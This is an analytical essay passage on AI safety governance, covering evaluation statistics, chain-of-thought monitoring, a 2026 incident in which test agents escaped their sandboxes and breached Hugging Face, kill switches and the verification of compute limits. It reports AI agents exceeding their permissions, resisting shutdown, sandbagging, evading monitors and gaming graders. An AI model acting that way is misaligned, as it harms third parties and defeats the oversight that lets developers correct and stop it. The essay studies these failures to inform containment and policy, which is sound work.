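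The work these proofs require can grow very quickly with the size of the network. Many networks contain units that are either active or inactive for a given input. Across inputs that produce the same pattern of active units, the network behaves like a simple linear formula, so a verifier can check them all at once. But 100 units have up to 2^100 patterns. Many never occur, and good methods can skip or combine others, though this doesn't always prevent the rapid growth.

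Some flaws may be hard to find even in a network of fixed size that always halts. Dalrymple and colleagues cite work showing that someone could plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, that is cryptographically hard to detect without knowing the trigger. For present systems, this kind of computational difficulty is a more serious obstacle than the halting problem, though it is often less absolute because better methods and different designs can reduce the work.

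### Which targets the theorems exclude

Rice's theorem rules out a governance target only if the target requires a checker that works on every possible program, always gives an answer and is never wrong. Most governance targets don't require all three.

| Target | Excluded by the theorems? | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| A test that correctly labels every possible AI program safe or unsafe | Yes | Nothing can make it possible |
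| A proof that a particular component follows a precise rule | No | A suitable rule and enough effort to prove compliance |
| A ban on releasing any system without a proof of a stated property | No | Willingness to refuse some harmless systems |
| A fixed limit on an agent's running time or access to tools | No | Enforcement that also covers any programs it starts |
| A risk below a stated level in stated conditions | No | Good evidence and an adequate model of the world |

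A promise that one particular AI is "guaranteed safe in all circumstances" is a less clear case. Turing's and Rice's theorems don't rule out a proof that one program is safe within a mathematical model. But "all circumstances" includes events that the model leaves out, so no such proof can guarantee safety in the real world. This limit comes from incomplete knowledge of the world and doesn't depend on the theorems.

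Few AI policy targets are this absolute. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires "effective" oversight, and Amodei's proposed tests would cover four named dangers. Even Tegmark's proposal in *Provably Safe AI* to outlaw human-level general AI without quantitative safety bounds would allow some risk. A legislature that wants a provable requirement has to specify the system, the property and the conditions. "The agent's software will never open a connection to an address outside this list" could meet that standard, but "the agent will never cause harm" could not.

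## Can developers show that a frontier model is safe and keep it contained?

The theorems do not rule out a claim that a model's risk is below a stated level in stated conditions, but such a claim needs evidence. For frontier models, much of this evidence comes from evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do. For instance, evaluators may test a model's ability by asking it to break into a practice computer, or its behaviour by giving it an opportunity to cheat or exceed its instructions.

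Completing a dangerous task shows that a model can do it, but failing is much weaker evidence that it can't, because the testers may have given the model too little time or the wrong tools, or the model may have underperformed deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. Behavioural tests can rule out rare failures only if testers run a very large number of them.

### What a clean test record proves

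If testers see no failures in n independent trials of a model, they can say with 95 per cent confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A model that fails with probability p on each use has a (1 − p)^n chance of getting through n trials without failing, and this chance is about 5 per cent when p = 3/n.

| Trials without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures a day at that rate, with a million uses |
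|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

After 3,000 trials without a failure, the true failure rate may be far below 0.1 per cent, or even zero, but the trials can't show that. Whether 1,000 failures a day would be tolerable depends on whether they are badly formatted spreadsheets or attacks on other people's computers.

The trials also have to be independent. Testers might reach 3,000 by running 30 scenarios 100 times each. If the model nearly always does the same thing in a given scenario, they have learned about only 30 situations, and the limit rises to about 10 per cent.

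A result of zero failures therefore means little without the number of trials. In one test, OpenAI gave models impossible or corrupted tasks to see whether they would exceed their permitted scope or stop and ask for help. According to the Michael Dukakis Institute, a US think tank, the company's GPT-5.6 Sol model exceeded its authorised target in 48 per cent of cases without the usual safeguards, and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, in 0 per cent. That is a large improvement, but 100 trials without a failure would still be consistent with a failure rate of 3 per cent. The institute also notes that the test was entirely internal.

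### When tests differ from real use

The rule of three assumes that the trials resemble real use. Suppose that 3,000 clean trials represent 99 per cent of uses well and the other 1 per cent not at all. The model might fail every time in the untested part, so the overall failure rate could be as high as

0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.011,

or about 11,000 failures a day at a million uses. More trials of the same kind would barely lower this figure.

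Tests can miss failures when real tasks run much longer than the tests do. An agent with a 1 in 10,000 chance of taking an unwanted action at each step has about a 0.1 per cent chance of taking at least one in a ten-step test, but a 63 per cent chance over 10,000 steps. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a long-running model exposed new kinds of failure that tests before deployment had missed. The company suspended access and added monitoring. When it replayed a small set of the original cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor.

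A model that recognises tests and behaves better in them creates a more serious problem. If it recognises 90 per cent of 3,000 trials, only the other 300 are informative, and the upper limit on its failure rate in real use rises from 0.1 to 1 per cent. If it recognises all of them, passing every trial sets no limit.

Testers can't easily measure how often models recognise that they are being tested. OpenAI tracks "metagaming", in which a model reasons about how it will be graded, rewarded or monitored. The company counts only cases where the model writes this reasoning down, so it would miss a model that recognised a test without mentioning it.

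### The measurement trap

Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco, in *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, treat test recognition as part of an older problem. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that once people know how they are being assessed, they optimise for the measure instead of the goal behind it. Volkswagen's engineers did this with diesel emissions by writing software that detected official tests and changed the car's performance during them. An AI developer could do the same, but Gasser and colleagues argue that a model can also adapt to its tests without anyone instructing it to.

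Test material can also leak into training. OpenAI disclosed that several standard benchmarks had accidentally ended up in GPT-4's training data, and researchers found similar contamination in Meta's Llama 2. A higher score may then reflect familiarity with the questions as well as greater ability.

A finished model's parameters don't change during testing, so it can adapt to an evaluation only through further training. Developers can keep some tests out of that training, though they may be tempted not to. Gasser and colleagues therefore overstate the problem when they claim that nothing prevents a model from adapting to an evaluation.

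Their remedies don't depend on the stronger claim. They recommend using several measures that constrain one another, employing evaluators with different incentives, and letting each benchmark expire unless someone shows that it still works. They also want more checks after release, though a March 2026 report from NIST, the US standards agency, found that the methods and even the terminology for these were still immature. Such checks would help with the mismatch between tests and actual use, but they would find some failures only after the public had been exposed to them.

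### Reading a model's reasoning

Frontier models usually write out intermediate steps, called the chain of thought, before they answer or act. Developers can have another model read this text for signs of trouble. For example, during an attack on another company's systems in July 2026, one OpenAI agent wrote that its actions were "arguably unauthorized".

Monitoring a model's chain of thought works only if the text continues to reflect what the model is doing. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reported that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being detected and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks without alerting the monitors.

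These results come largely from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors, so they show its ability to do so rather than how often it would try unprompted. OpenAI found no sign that Astra was hiding messages in ordinary-looking text, and suggested that the risk may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra also received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misbehaviour. But if those flags depended partly on the chain of thought, Astra may have received fewer partly because its chain of thought reveals less.

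If an automated grader sees the chain of thought during training and marks down suspicious passages, the model may learn to omit such passages without changing its behaviour. OpenAI therefore recommends hiding the chain of thought from graders, according to the Indian Express article *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass people. The first threshold would depend on whether developers could reliably monitor a model's behaviour (News, *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, 2026). OpenAI suggested defining thresholds partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options.

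Perplexity may be a rough guide to capability, but it doesn't show whether anyone can follow a model's reasoning. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that laboratories' figures are hard to compare and that perplexity misses gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). OpenAI's published figures also come from its own internal code, so outsiders can't verify them.

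### The July 2026 escape

The July attack happened while OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit security flaws. The agents ran in sandboxes that were meant to keep them off the internet and, in most cases, separate from one another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents got past both restrictions, shared their discoveries on an improvised message board and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to the technical report OpenAI published the same day.

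| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves a note for other agents during a training run |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet; around this time, an internal team notices an agent using the message board and some of the forbidden access |
| 27 June | A security alert leads responders to the activity, but on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken control of an internal service and takes the service offline |
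| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19 July | A new alert prompts OpenAI to investigate more widely |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its own agents to the attack |

OpenAI took 11 days to detect the second escape, and the investigation that uncovered the full incident came 54 days after the agents first gained internet access. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face detected and contained the attack without knowing who was responsible.

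The agents got out through previously unknown flaws in software that the sandbox relied on. A developer can reduce the number of such flaws but can't be sure it has found them all. The slow response is easier to fix. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company "missed and failed to act on" several warnings. The people who saw the June alert had found the message board, but either no rule required them to stop the test or they didn't understand why they should.

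Some of the pressure on the agents came from the test. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board. Agents that couldn't find a legitimate solution looked for answers elsewhere. Some carried on attacking Hugging Face after they found the right answer, because they wrongly believed that the grader would require more. Other agents refused to take part, but their refusals didn't stop the attack.

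The incident also shows a conflict between measuring a model and containing it. OpenAI had removed some safeguards to test what the models could really do. It later found that its normal ChatGPT setup and instructions could reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. A developer may underestimate a model's abilities if it tests with those safeguards on, but testing without them requires much stronger containment.

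### What changed, and how well it works

OpenAI paused some of its training while it improved its safeguards, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It isolated untrusted code more strictly and extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning runs and evaluations in which models at least as capable as Sol use tools. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that classifiers check the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass possible problems to automated investigators. These examine the model's actions and any available reasoning, and send serious cases to staff. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring uses extra compute equal to about 20 per cent of the inference compute being monitored, which is expensive but something a frontier company can afford.

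OpenAI tested the system by replaying the July activity. An alert reached the security team about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the point at which the agents had breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because OpenAI had used what it learned from the investigation to make its monitors better at catching that kind of behaviour, so they would be expected to do well on the replay.

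In a new incident on 20 September, an OpenAI model in training exploited a network fault and gained limited access to the internet. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Detection had improved greatly since July, but the new isolation still failed within weeks of its introduction.

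By November, OpenAI had decided to train frontier models without live internet access. It also had teams of its strongest models repeatedly try to break out, so that staff could close the gaps the models found. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concluded that OpenAI should not rely on sandboxing alone and described several layers of protection. Like repeated human checks, these layers protect much less if they can fail together. For example, if an agent that escapes the sandbox can also disable the monitor, the monitor adds very little.

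### What a safety case has to establish

A safety case brings such evidence together in one argument. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), Feakins, Habli and Morgan trace the method to safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extended it to decisions about whether to develop a model as well as whether to release it.

The argument starts from a main claim, such as "continuing this training run will not cause serious harm outside the company". Its writers break the claim into premises, give evidence for each, state their assumptions and explain why the premises together support the claim. A reviewer can then challenge a particular premise, which is harder with a long report that only lists test results.

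On 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning could continue. The documentation would cover the model's alignment (whether it acts as its developers intend), containment and monitoring. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* already required safeguards during development for models that reached its "Critical" level of capability.

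Under the proposal, according to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, another member of staff would look for holes in the case and write a dissenting report. OpenAI would also give auditors enough access to check the case. Each of the senior reviewers, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, could veto the run. However, these reviewers all work for the company that wants to finish the run, so they may be reluctant to use the veto. Training would also pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a priority alert in time, or if a new discovery might invalidate the case.

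A safety case for training is harder to write than one for a finished model. The model changes throughout the run, so evidence from an earlier version may not apply to a later one. The writers have to predict the behaviour of a model that doesn't exist yet, or set points at which training pauses until staff have tested the latest version.

The table sets out premises that such a case might use and how well a developer like OpenAI could support each in late 2026.

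| Premise | Main evidence | Current support |
|---|---|---|
| The model could not do serious harm even if it tried | Tests of ability | Unavailable for Astra in cybersecurity, because OpenAI rates its ability as Critical |
| The model will not try to exceed its permissions | Tests of behaviour | Improving, but OpenAI says it cannot yet fully rely on alignment |
| The sandbox will hold | Repeated attempts to break out | Good against known attacks, but containment failed in July and September |
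| Monitors will notice an escape in time | Replays and the September alert | Fairly good for visible behaviour, weaker if the model conceals its reasoning |
| Staff can stop a job once they decide to | Design of the shutdown system | Good within the developer's own systems, though without published independent tests |

On this evidence, a developer can make a reasonable case that it would notice and stop many escapes during training, but not yet a strong case that a model with Astra's abilities will never escape. A regulator could require the first case now, as long as it also asked how much damage an agent could do before anyone stopped it.

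### Stopping a model in the developer's own data centre

*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, a central system for stopping research jobs that OpenAI introduced in November 2026. Every job receives an identification number, and any job that uses agents must be linked to an approved safety case. Whenever a job requests output from a model, the software running the model checks with Control Room that the job still has permission. If staff or a monitor has withdrawn permission, the model produces nothing more for that job. If Control Room goes down, all requests are blocked.

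Control Room doesn't depend on the model's cooperation. Even if an agent disregarded a stop order, it would receive no further output from the model. This matters because some OpenAI models bypassed a shutdown mechanism in tests by the research group Palisade in May 2025, as reported in Windows Central's *Elon Musk "concerned" by ChatGPT ignoring 7 shutdown commands in a row*.

OpenAI says a model's output ends at most 35 seconds after an instruction to stop, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new kill switch can stop ‘rogue’ AI models in 35 seconds*. Most of the delay could come before that instruction. Under the August rules, OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. For the most serious alerts, staff then have up to 30 minutes to establish a false alarm before they are expected to pause the activity. A case that used all of this time would take just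 over an hour to stop, and the 35 seconds would be about 1 per cent of the total. Faster detection and decisions would therefore help far more than removing the last 35 seconds.

CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has published no independent test results and no figures on how often it has used the kill switch or how many stops were false alarms. The research process may keep running after the model's output ends. Software that an agent had already installed on another company's computers could also keep running, so stopping the model would not by itself end an attack.

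Control Room is also software, so an agent that took over the machines that check permissions might be able to defeat it. In July the agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, argued in 2025 that emergency stops should be built into the hardware, because software safeguards rely on the hardware being secure and on someone being able to shut it off. TechRadar's *'The models are really devious'* reports that he wanted such switches in the clusters of chips that run AI. The switches would give operators another way to stop a model, but only on equipment the operators control.

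### Stopping copies elsewhere

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it from customers, because they send requests and receive answers but never hold the weights. OpenAI already has systems for taking down models it serves this way. If another company hosts the weights, the developer also needs that company's cooperation.

Stolen or escaped copies are much harder to stop, because someone has to find them first. Suppose 100 copies are on different systems and investigators have a 99 per cent chance of finding and stopping each one. If the outcomes are independent, the probability of stopping all 100 is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. Whoever controls a surviving copy can also make more. Authorities could cut power or network connections across a region, but this would also disrupt hospitals and payments, and it might miss copies elsewhere or on machines with their own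 power.

An emergency stop is therefore realistic for an escaped model mainly while few copies exist and they run on machines whose owners are known and willing to help. Protecting the weights preserves this option better than a faster switch would. After the July incident, OpenAI locked away the weights of the model mainly responsible, and it later began encrypting saved versions of Astra.

A developer cannot recall a model's weights after publishing them. It can remove the official download, and hosting sites can delete the copies they find, which makes the model harder to obtain. But anyone who already has a copy can still run it, and can retrain it to remove its safeguards. A safety case for publishing weights therefore has to cover altered versions of the model as well as the one the developer tested.

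## Can limits on AI training be verified?

Unlike a developer monitoring its own models, a regulator or rival state verifying a limit on training has to check machines controlled by someone else, who may be trying to deceive it. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) includes claims about the properties of a training run among those that verification could cover. Outsiders can't see those properties directly, so most proposals rely on measuring compute instead.

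*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives three reasons for this choice. Compute is detectable, because large training runs need buildings full of equipment and a lot of electricity. It is excludable, because governments can deny people access to advanced chips. It can also be counted in floating-point operations.

### How many chips a training run needs

The compute that a chip supplies depends on its speed, how much of that speed it achieves in practice, and how long it runs. Suppose a chip can perform 10^15 operations per second but spends much of its time waiting for data, so that it achieves 40 per cent of that. In 180 days it performs

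10^15 × 0.4 × 180 × 86,400 ≈ 6.2 × 10^21 FLOP.

The table shows how many such chips a run would need. It also assumes each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and its share of the other equipment.

| Size of training run (FLOP) | Chips needed for 180 days | Electric power |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 160 | 0.2 megawatts |
| 10^25 | 1,600 | 2 megawatts |
| 10^26 | 16,000 | 22 megawatts |
| 10^27 | 160,000 | 220 megawatts |

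The bottom row is close to the current frontier. William Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, told Nautilus that OpenAI probably trained Astra on more than 100,000 chips over four to six months. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, and gives its developer extra duties. A 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP. Ansari points out that both rules relied on developers' own figures, with no independent technical way to confirm them.

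### Six ways to check

A chip register would track advanced chips much as nuclear inspectors account for uranium. The factory gives each chip a unique identifier, and the chip's owners report where it goes until it is destroyed. This is practical partly because fewer than two dozen plants made chips of this class in 2023. To check a chip's location, servers in known places can send it a coded question and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within ten milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. The weak point is the secret key the chip uses to sign its answers. Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's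 location.

Inspectors can also visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure no one removes any. Scher and Thiergart think these inspections could start immediately if governments allowed them. But inspections take a lot of labour, and counting chips does not show what they are computing.

Electricity meters and satellites can help find large undeclared sites. A big training run draws a lot of power for months, and infrared images can show the heat from a data centre. But climate simulations and financial models can have similar power profiles. Ansari found no published estimate of how often power monitoring would misclassify such work as AI training.

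Workload classifiers are meant to identify AI training from patterns in power use, network traffic and chip activity. In one set of tests, they did so with 95 per cent accuracy across ten kinds of model. Because forbidden runs would be rare, most alarms could still be false at that accuracy. If 10 of 1,000 large jobs were forbidden runs, and a classifier were right 95 per cent of the time about both these and the harmless jobs, it would flag nine or ten forbidden runs and about 50 harmless jobs. Roughly five in six of its alarms would then be false. Nobody has systematically tested such classifiers against operators who disguise their work.

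On-chip metering would count the operations inside the chip. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, already has such counters, but Nvidia designed them to find faults, and an owner could tamper with them through the chip's built-in software. Ansari describes two more secure designs. One spreads thousands of tiny security blocks across the chip, and each block disables the circuit it controls when an authorised allowance of computation runs out. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each would take up 400 million of the H100's 80 billion transistors, or 0.5 per cent. The other design, called FlexHEG, puts a separate processor in a tamper-proof case to monitor everything that enters and leaves the AI chip.

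Neither of these designs has a working prototype. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and that it would take another four years for their use to become sufficiently widespread. If the firms began in January 2027, the meters would come into wide use between mid-2032 and the start of 2035.

A verifier can use cryptographic proof of training to check a developer's account of a particular training run. During the run, the developer saves snapshots of the model's weights at intervals and records which data it used between them. It also gives the verifier a hash of each snapshot, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the snapshot later. The verifier reruns randomly chosen segments of the training and checks that they produce the recorded weights. If 2 per cent of the segments were false, rerunning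 150 segments would expose at least one false one about 95 per cent of the time. The rerun needs a data centre that both sides trust, and researchers have not yet developed a protocol that is both efficient and provably secure.

A proof like this does not cover runs that the developer did not declare, so verifiers would also have to account for the rest of the chips' time. Under the assumptions above, a data centre with 200,000 chips can perform about 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP in 180 days. If its owner could prove what the chips did for 95 per cent of that time, the remaining 5 per cent would allow about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is too little for a secret run of 10^27 FLOP but six times the EU's threshold.

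### Which methods are ready

Ansari rated 20 mechanisms on a four-step scale based on technology readiness levels. Several appear more than once in the table because a simple version is ready sooner than one that can withstand cheating.

| Rating | Monitoring | Verification | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployable now | Cloud providers' records; workload classification with cooperative operators; rough power monitoring; analysis of trade data | Physical inspection | Refusing cloud access; export controls; reporting rules for large runs; restrictions on chipmaking equipment |
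| Near-term | Classification that resists evasion; identity checks on cloud customers; location checks by software; chip registers | Attestation that uses existing commercial security features | Limits on the size of clusters; full control of chip production |
| Needs research | On-chip metering; tamper-resistant location checks | Proof of training; secure reports on a chip's workload; FlexHEG; attestation that resists states | Off-switches in chips; remote disablement; licences built into hardware |
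| Speculative | None | Training runs that several parties must approve cryptographically | Networking limits built into chips; remote disablement that states would accept |

Ansari concludes that the mechanisms a treaty needs most, including on-chip metering, proof of training and hardware enforcement, are the least mature. A national regulator can do a lot with the top row, because it can demand records from a cloud company and fine it for lying. Rival states have no such power over each other, so they would depend more on evidence that is hard to fake.

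The ratings are the assessment of one researcher, Ansari, who reviewed published work and took the more cautious view when sources disagreed. They also depend on the opponent. A company that wants to avoid paperwork will probably attack the software, while a state can open a chip in a laboratory and alter its circuits. But even a state could hardly do that to thousands of chips. Ansari is more worried that a state might hide a flaw in the design or at the factory, which would affect every chip in a production run. No hardware is completely tamper-proof, so for agreements between states Ansari would settle for hardware that shows signs of tampering, on the model of nuclear inspections.

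### Two reports on what states could verify

In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart wrote about how the United States and China might check each other's compliance with an AI agreement. They assumed that both governments strongly wanted an agreement but that either might use its full resources to cheat. They concluded that verification was probably feasible even if governments needed it very soon. Although they said the vast majority of the methods they studied needed years of research, they believed that physical access could often replace the missing technology. If a state refused inspectors, most of the case for early verification would disappear.

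Scher and Thiergart were less confident about other parts of verification. They thought secret data centres might be hard to find and operators could probably disguise what their chips were doing. Countries might also want to confirm properties of each other's models, but they warned that many important properties could be impossible to verify while the science of evaluation was so immature.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, considered a narrower problem: how to oversee the use of thousands of advanced chips over several months without exposing confidential information. They drew on existing research and 18 interviews with experts, and published the results before formal peer review. They described six layers of verification:

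- security features inside the chips
- devices that intercept data passing between chips
- sensors that measure such things as power use, with separate computers to check the owner's account of the work
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence.

Baker and colleagues found plausible ways to make each layer work, and thought states could eventually be confident in the results. But they expected that states could evade the three technical layers until research made substantial progress. The three layers that rely on people need less preparation, though nobody knows how well they would work. Whistleblowing and interviews could both fail if a small, loyal team kept quiet.

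They deliberately left out smaller-scale computing to avoid intruding on ordinary users. They also did not address whether a rule would achieve its purpose even if everyone obeyed it.

The two reports differ in tone largely because they would require different concessions from states. Scher and Thiergart relied on intrusive access so that verification could start early, whereas Baker and colleagues wanted to protect secrets, which requires technology that doesn't yet exist.

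### Does training leave a signature?

Koonin argues that AI training has no "unique observable footprint" that inspectors could look for. Enrichment plants, by contrast, are visible from space, and even biological weapons programmes may leave clues, such as orders for dangerous DNA sequences or a campaign to vaccinate the attacker's own population. He says nobody could distinguish, for example, the training of a 70-billion-parameter model on a rented cloud cluster from a weather-forecasting job.

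A common rule of thumb puts the FLOP needed to train a language model at six times its number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in its training data. With 10 trillion tokens, Koonin's model would take

6 × (7 × 10^10) × 10^13 = 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP.

That is about 700 chips running for 180 days and drawing roughly one megawatt. His argument is strong at this scale because the run would fit inside an ordinary data centre.

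Koonin's argument is weaker for frontier models. OpenAI trained Astra at Stargate, a data centre in Texas larger than New York's Central Park, and Fithian says that OpenAI has more AI hardware than all of China. A rival state could easily notice such a site. Koonin would still be right that a satellite can't tell whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions. But that is a reason to send inspectors, and they would know which site to visit, contrary to what his comparison with nuclear weapons suggests.

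An operator evading the limits could avoid a single conspicuous site by distributing the training run. Chips in training normally have to exchange large amounts of data, which favours keeping them together, but newer methods need much less communication. Start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across several continents over ordinary internet connections. The computers that trained one of these models, INTELLECT-1, synchronised only once every 38 minutes. An operator could also hide a run by splitting it among cloud companies. One analysis that Ansari cites shows how the training of an older model, BLOOM, could have passed as 58 separate jobs.

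A cheat could use the same method to divide a run of 10^27 FLOP among 100 sites, each with 1,600 chips and drawing only about two megawatts. Researchers don't know whether such methods can keep up with frontier training, and the cheat would still need at least 160,000 chips in total. This is why Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres.

Another proposal is to limit how much data can leave each group of chips. A group of 128 chips could then still answer questions, which mostly means sending out text, but could not efficiently join a larger training run. The limit would have to be very strict. At two bytes per parameter, one full exchange of updates for a 70-billion-parameter model contains 140 gigabytes. A US Commerce Department consultation raised the idea of a limit of one gigabyte per second. The exchange would then take 140 seconds, which would hardly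 slow a run that synchronises every 38 minutes. At one megabyte per second, it would take about 39 hours. A group of chips writing 10,000 words a second would still need less than a tenth of that capacity. The stricter limit would seriously obstruct training, but it would also prevent some legitimate uses, such as generating large amounts of video.

Smuggling could leave chips off the register. Traders have diverted restricted chips to China through third countries, although most assessments that Ansari cites considered the quantities small. Whether a quantity is small enough to ignore depends on the training limit. A hidden stock of 1,600 chips is only 1 per cent of what a 10^27 run needs, but it is enough for a run at the EU's threshold.

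### Why a fixed cap weakens

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. Suppose this efficiency triples every year and the law caps training at 10^27 FLOP. After five years, a developer could obey the cap and still train a model that would have needed 243 times the cap at the start. To keep the same limit on capability, the government would have to lower the cap to about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, less than half the EU's present threshold. That would bring many more developers under the rule.

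The same progress helps anyone who trains in secret. The next table shows how many of the chips described earlier it would take, in 180 days, to match a model that needs 160,000 chips today. It includes slower and faster rates of progress because no particular rate is certain to continue.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Chips after 5 years | Chips after 10 years | Time until 2,000 chips are enough |
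|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 5,000 | 160 | 6.3 years |
| 3 times | 660 | 3 | 4.0 years |
| 5 times | 51 | Less than 1 | 2.7 years |

The ten-year figures are extrapolations, and gains may slow as researchers use up the easier improvements. A limit on training could slow progress further by preventing large experiments. Even so, at a threefold gain, a run that now needs one of the world's largest data centres would fall within about four years to the lower end of what Baker and colleagues set out to oversee.

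*Is a pause enforceable*, a post about the paper *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), suggests that every policy may have a breakdown point, a training run size below which no one can enforce a limit. If so, enforcement fails once training becomes efficient enough that a dangerous model needs less compute than that. Better monitoring would delay this by lowering the breakdown point.

Developers can also get round a cap without any general advance in efficiency. Ansari lists four routes from work by Pistillo and Villalobos:

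- fine-tuning an existing model, which typically takes less than 1 per cent of the compute used for pretraining
- reusing a larger model, for instance by training a smaller one to imitate it
- starting with a small model and adding parameters later
- using more compute when the model answers.

The last of these is particularly awkward because the existing thresholds cover only training. *Beyond Training* (2026) estimates that a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10^24 in one that reasons at length or tries many answers. Governments can revise their thresholds. The EU's AI Act allows for this but has no formula for automatic adjustment. One study that Ansari cites recommends raising the EU's threshold to 10^26 FLOP, which would exempt models that have become ordinary but would not cover dangerous models that need less compute.

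### Assurance and secrecy

The most reliable ways to verify limits on AI training tend to reveal the most confidential information. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that governments needn't wait for verification technology that protects secrets. It proposes that American and Chinese inspectors work inside each other's frontier AI companies, with broad physical access and permission to read internal messages and work records. Hiding training from these inspectors would be much harder than hiding it from a power meter.

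But inspectors would also learn how the other side builds its models. A government that later left the agreement could use those methods, so inspections might spread the capabilities that the agreement was meant to restrain. Giving inspectors access to a model's weights would be riskier still, because a thief could take years of work in a single file. Some companies' data centres may also handle military work that their governments would never let a rival see.

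Some other methods, such as a power meter or a limit on data connections, reveal little about a model but don't prove which model the chips are running. Trusted execution environments are a middle option. They are protected areas of a chip that run agreed code and sign a report of the result. A developer could use one to prove that it had run a particular safety test without handing over the model. The versions that Ansari examined worked on only one AI chip at a time, whereas frontier training needs many thousands. Researchers have also repeatedly broken the security of similar systems in ordinary processors. Ansari considers perfect privacy and perfect verification "fundamentally in tension".

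The agreement's scope also affects how much inspectors need to see. If it covers only large training runs, they don't need to monitor most users. If it also bans research into better training methods, they have to stop people from using existing AI models for that research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers automated filters that would read the prompts and outputs of every model capable of such work. The paper notes that running a model takes relatively few chips, so the filters would give high confidence only if they covered virtually every relevant cluster. A small gap in coverage therefore matters much more for a ban on research than for a limit on large training runs.

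Each state would also suspect that the other's monitoring equipment contained a hidden way to copy data or shut down its computers. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides vet the equipment and that several parties approve any enforcement action. Governments could begin testing such equipment before they agree on a limit. IFP, a US think tank, recommends using the existing US-China dialogue to prepare verification measures.

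### The hardwired pause

In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed a pause in frontier training that would depend less on monitoring what chips compute. Factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and make inference-only chips instead. Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, two of the researchers, told Nautilus that the plan could stop frontier training for about ten years while people kept using existing models. The plan would also reduce the conflict over secrecy, because inspectors have less need to know what a chip is computing if it can't train a model.

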